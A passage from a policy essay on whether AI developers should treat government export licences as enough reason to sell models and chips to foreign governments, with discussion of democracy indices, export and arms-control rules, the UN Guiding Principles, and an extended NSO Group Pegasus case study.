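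Neither elections nor treaties predict who needs a licence. Brazil and Israel have the same Freedom House score, and Brazil also has a defence treaty with the United States, yet Brazil's ministries need a licence and Israel's probably don't. India has no such treaty and V-Dem classes it as an autocracy, but it belongs to the favoured group A:5. The Diffusion Rule's middle tier included states with Freedom House scores from 9 (Saudi Arabia) to 96 (Switzerland). The developers' lists of supported countries don't follow the scores either. Saudi Arabia and China have the same score, but both companies support Saudi Arabia and not China.

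Two other concerns better explain the chip column: the risk that chips end up in China, and how much Washington values its relationship with the buyer. The risk of diversion explains Brazil's entry, and the UAE's bargain with Washington probably explains its approved list. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that access to the best models will follow the same pattern, with close allies negotiating for stronger versions and other partners getting more limited ones.

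Even on national security, a developer cannot infer much from the fact that the government has not restricted a buyer. By June 2026, a panel from several departments had approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

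### Elected governments that weaken courts and the press

A developer that used a democracy measure instead of the export categories would have to choose which measure to use, because they differ in how they treat elected governments that undermine other institutions.

India best shows the difference between political rights and civil liberties. Freedom House gives it 31 of 40 points for political rights, one more than Brazil, but only 31 of 60 for civil liberties. Its total has fallen from 76 to 62 since 2005, and it dropped from Free to Partly Free in 2020. Because Freedom House adds the two scores together, points for good elections can partly offset points lost because journalists are afraid.

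V-Dem's measure of electoral democracy includes freedom of expression and association. V-Dem can therefore classify a country whose government harasses journalists and restricts civil society as an electoral autocracy, even if officials count every vote honestly. This approach is reasonable, since voters need information as well as ballots. But India still seems to qualify as a democracy if the test is whether voters can remove their rulers. In 2024, Indian voters deprived the prime minister's party of its majority, which is hard to imagine in Saudi Arabia.

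The category boundaries also matter less than they appear to. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call them arbitrary in a commentary printed with the report, because the underlying scores are continuous. Britain, Israel and Brazil are all close enough to the boundary that they might really be liberal democracies. A developer that supplied only electoral and liberal democracies would be relying heavily on small differences in expert opinion.

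Neither measure identifies the people a particular sale will affect. Freedom House gives Israel a score of 73 but scores the West Bank (22) and Gaza (2) separately, as it does Indian Kashmir and Tibet. A company that checked Israel's score before selling Unit 8200 a tool for searching Palestinian phone calls would be using the score for the wrong territory.

Nord and colleagues report that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for liberal democracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because media freedom declined and Congress failed to hold the executive accountable. Elections were largely unaffected, so voters can still remove the officials who issue export licences, but Congress now oversees those officials less. An American developer therefore has somewhat less reason to rely on its government's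 approval than it had in 2024.

### Export rules that cover repression

Some export rules do require officials to consider repression. Under the EAR's crime-control provisions, sellers need a licence to send police equipment such as fingerprint analysers and lie detectors to most countries outside NATO. Officials normally approve these sales unless there is civil disorder in the area or a risk that the buyer will use the equipment to abuse human rights. Since 2020 they have applied the same test to most items that need a licence for other reasons, if the buyer could use them for such abuse.

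BIS could therefore refuse chips to an interior ministry on human rights grounds. But the test applies only when another rule requires a licence, so it doesn't cover the same ministry's account with a hosted model. In July 2024 BIS proposed adding certain facial-recognition systems to the crime controls, but it had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office.

The Arms Trade Treaty has a stricter test for conventional weapons. Under Article 7, a government must assess whether the buyer could use the weapons to commit serious violations of human rights or of the laws of war. It must consider ways to reduce the danger, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. Britain, Brazil and China are parties to the treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it did not intend to join. The treaty covers tanks, warships, rifles and similar weapons,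 but not AI models. A test of this kind also depends on the officials who apply it, as China's membership illustrates.

One of the European Union's eight criteria for arms exports obliges member states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression. Members may consider their commercial interests, but these must not affect how they apply the criteria. Each government still makes its own assessment. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany suspended arms exports to Saudi Arabia and France did not.

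The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation contains the rule closest to an AI developer's problem. It covers cyber-surveillance items, meaning products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. National authorities can require a licence for such an item even if it is not on the control list, when the buyer may intend to use it for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such an intention through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

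The message-sorting tool would probably count as a cyber-surveillance item if the ministry used it secretly, but a general chatbot would not, because it wasn't designed for spying. The rule also weakens the argument that companies can leave judgement to officials, because officials rely on companies to investigate their customers. BIS relies on them too when it tells exporters to look for red flags.

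### Responsibility beyond the law

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, governments have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights. The companies' responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations protecting human rights", so legal approval is not enough to meet it. A company should check for harms that its products may contribute to, use whatever influence it has to prevent them, and consider ending a business relationship if it cannot prevent them.

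The principles are not binding law, and a company can endorse them without changing much. They also don't cover how a company should respond when officials know something it doesn't. But they partly address the worry about private foreign policy, because a company that follows them examines its own contribution to harm rather than deciding who should govern a country.

A refusal to sell is very different from ITT's conduct in Chile in this respect. In 1971 Polaroid announced that it would stop selling to the South African government, which used its film for the passbooks that controlled black people's movements. American law still allowed the sales. Polaroid was deciding what to do with its own film, and few people would now accuse it of usurping American foreign policy. Its experience also shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. In 1977 it emerged that Polaroid's local distributor had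 secretly kept supplying the government.

### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, is the best test of the argument because it had both government licences and its own human rights policy. Its main product, Pegasus, breaks into a phone and secretly copies the owner's messages. The company needs approval from Israel's Ministry of Defense to export, and according to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), the ministry does its own human rights analysis of potential customers.

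NSO described its own checks as stricter than most countries' export controls. It had 60 customers in 40 countries, had turned down more than $300 million in sales on human rights grounds, and listed over 55 countries it would not supply. Customers could target only specific phone numbers, with approval from a court or another decision-maker independent of the user. NSO also said it was committed to the UN Guiding Principles, and claimed to be the first company in its industry to adopt policies aimed at following them fully.

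NSO Group reported that over three years, allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5 percent of the instances in which customers had used Pegasus, its spyware. That figure is not very reassuring, because people can complain about secret software only if they find it, and most never have their phones examined.

Many targets of NSO Group's spyware were plainly not terrorists. Amnesty International's *Israeli spyware firm NSO must match words with action* (2019) listed at least 24 human rights defenders, journalists and parliamentarians in Mexico, three Saudi activists, the Emirati campaigner Ahmed Mansoor and an Amnesty employee. Amnesty supported a lawsuit to make Israel's defence ministry revoke NSO's export licence. A Tel Aviv court rejected the suit in July 2020, according to Amnesty International's *Court rejects bid to revoke notorious spyware firm NSO Group’s export licence* (2020).

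Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now points out in Panagiotopoulos (2026), *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, that Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, among others. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel's position in important United Nations votes after they obtained Pegasus. Israeli officials may have thought the deals were good for Israel, and Israeli voters could judge them on that. But the Saudi activists had no vote in Israel, and the officials were not bargaining for their safety.

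Elected governments abused Pegasus too. Under Poland's previous government, Pegasus repeatedly infected the phone of Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the main opposition group's 2019 election campaign. Voters removed that government in 2023, and on 3 December 2026 prosecutors charged nine people in the surveillance investigation (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Nothing similar has happened in Saudi Arabia, so this is evidence for the value of elections, though the charges came seven years after the campaign.

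#### The US listing

In November 2021, the United States put NSO on the Entity List after determining that the company had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it maliciously against officials, journalists, activists and others. The United States said it was "not taking action against countries or governments" where the listed companies were based, according to JNS's *US blacklists Israeli cyber surveillance companies NSO Group and Candiru*. But Israel's government had licensed the exports, so the United States was punishing a company for sales that the company's own elected government had allowed.

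An American developer that considers a home-government licence sufficient would have to side with NSO here. It could reply that Israel's licensing was lax and American licensing is better. But it would then be judging how well a government examines buyers, which is the kind of judgement it had hoped to avoid.

The listing is also a flawed guide to who deserves supply. NSO was still on the blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). However, a group of American investors has bought the company, and its chairman is now David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel whom President Trump calls a friend. Panagiotopoulos notes that a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the Entity List covers only foreign companies. NSO could then escape the restriction without changing its customers.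 NSO says the listing was "entirely political", and this charge is harder to dismiss because Washington delays other listings for diplomatic reasons.

#### The WhatsApp judgment

WhatsApp sued NSO after NSO's Pegasus spyware was used against about 1,400 of its users in 2019. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for, but American courts rejected this. WhatsApp won its claims under federal and Californian computer-crime law and for breach of its terms of service, as the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) recounts.

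In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO. In October the judge cut this to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Including compensation for WhatsApp's costs, the award is now $4.4 million. NSO has appealed, and in August 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to change the result, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

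The $4.4 million is small next to the $300 million in business that NSO says it gave up, so the injunction probably matters more. WhatsApp has struggled to enforce it. It accused NSO of new attacks in June 2026, but in October the judge declined to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had not given enough detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had feared that explaining how it detects spyware would help spyware makers avoid detection.

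NSO's main defence has long been that it neither operates Pegasus nor sees how customers use it. Documents from the case also suggest that NSO, not its customers, operated the software, and Poland's prime minister now alleges that the company had access to the Polish surveillance data. If NSO could see the targets, it could have stopped some of the abuse. If it couldn't, its promise that customers would target only criminals rested on their word. An AI developer that hands over a model for a classified network has to rely on its customer's word in the same way.

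NSO's record also counts against trusting companies to judge for themselves. Its vetting rejected many buyers but still let through several governments with terrible records. The company earned money on each sale it approved, and it kept its customers' names secret, so the public could not check its reasons. Outside researchers, journalists and WhatsApp's engineers uncovered much of what the Israeli ministry and NSO's own committees had missed or accepted.

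### Three ways to treat a licence

A developer deciding whether to sell could treat a licence as sufficient, as necessary but not sufficient, or as evidence. Suppose BIS grants a licence for the interior ministry's chips after concluding that they are unlikely to reach China, and the ministry then asks the developer for the message-sorting tool.

If the licence is sufficient, the developer can supply the tool. This rule is simple and predictable, and it prevents companies from favouring countries they like. But the officials examined where the chips would go. They may never have considered the dissidents whose messages the tool would sort, in which case they made no judgement about that use for the developer to defer to.

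If a licence is necessary but not sufficient, the developer obeys a refusal but makes its own check after an approval. This fits both the UN Guiding Principles and ordinary commercial freedom, since a licence permits a sale but does not require it. The approach gives little guidance where the law requires no licence, as is usual for hosted models. It can also lead to abuses like those involving NSO Group's spyware if the developer only asks the customer to promise good behaviour. Outside auditors, published criteria and the ability to cut off a customer would make the check more effective.

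The licence's value as evidence depends on what officials examined and how much they knew. The chip licence is good evidence that the ministry is unlikely to pass its chips to China, but very weak evidence that it will leave dissidents alone. A European authority's approval of a surveillance product would be better evidence about the risk of repression, if the authority had seriously examined that risk. A company eager for a contract may find any approval persuasive, even if officials never examined the relevant risk.

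The second and third answers work well together. The developer should normally obey a refusal, as Anthropic did in June. An approval should settle only the questions that officials examined, which leaves the developer to examine the rest. The pharmacist similarly relies on the doctor for the diagnosis, but she doesn't hand over a dose that would kill the patient just because a doctor signed for it.

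The X-ray model requires little of this extra work. The developer should refuse to sell the message-sorting tool even if it has a licence. If officials think the sale would help to free political prisoners, they can tell the developer, and it should listen. But they would have to explain why the prisoners' release requires selling a tool for finding more people to imprison.
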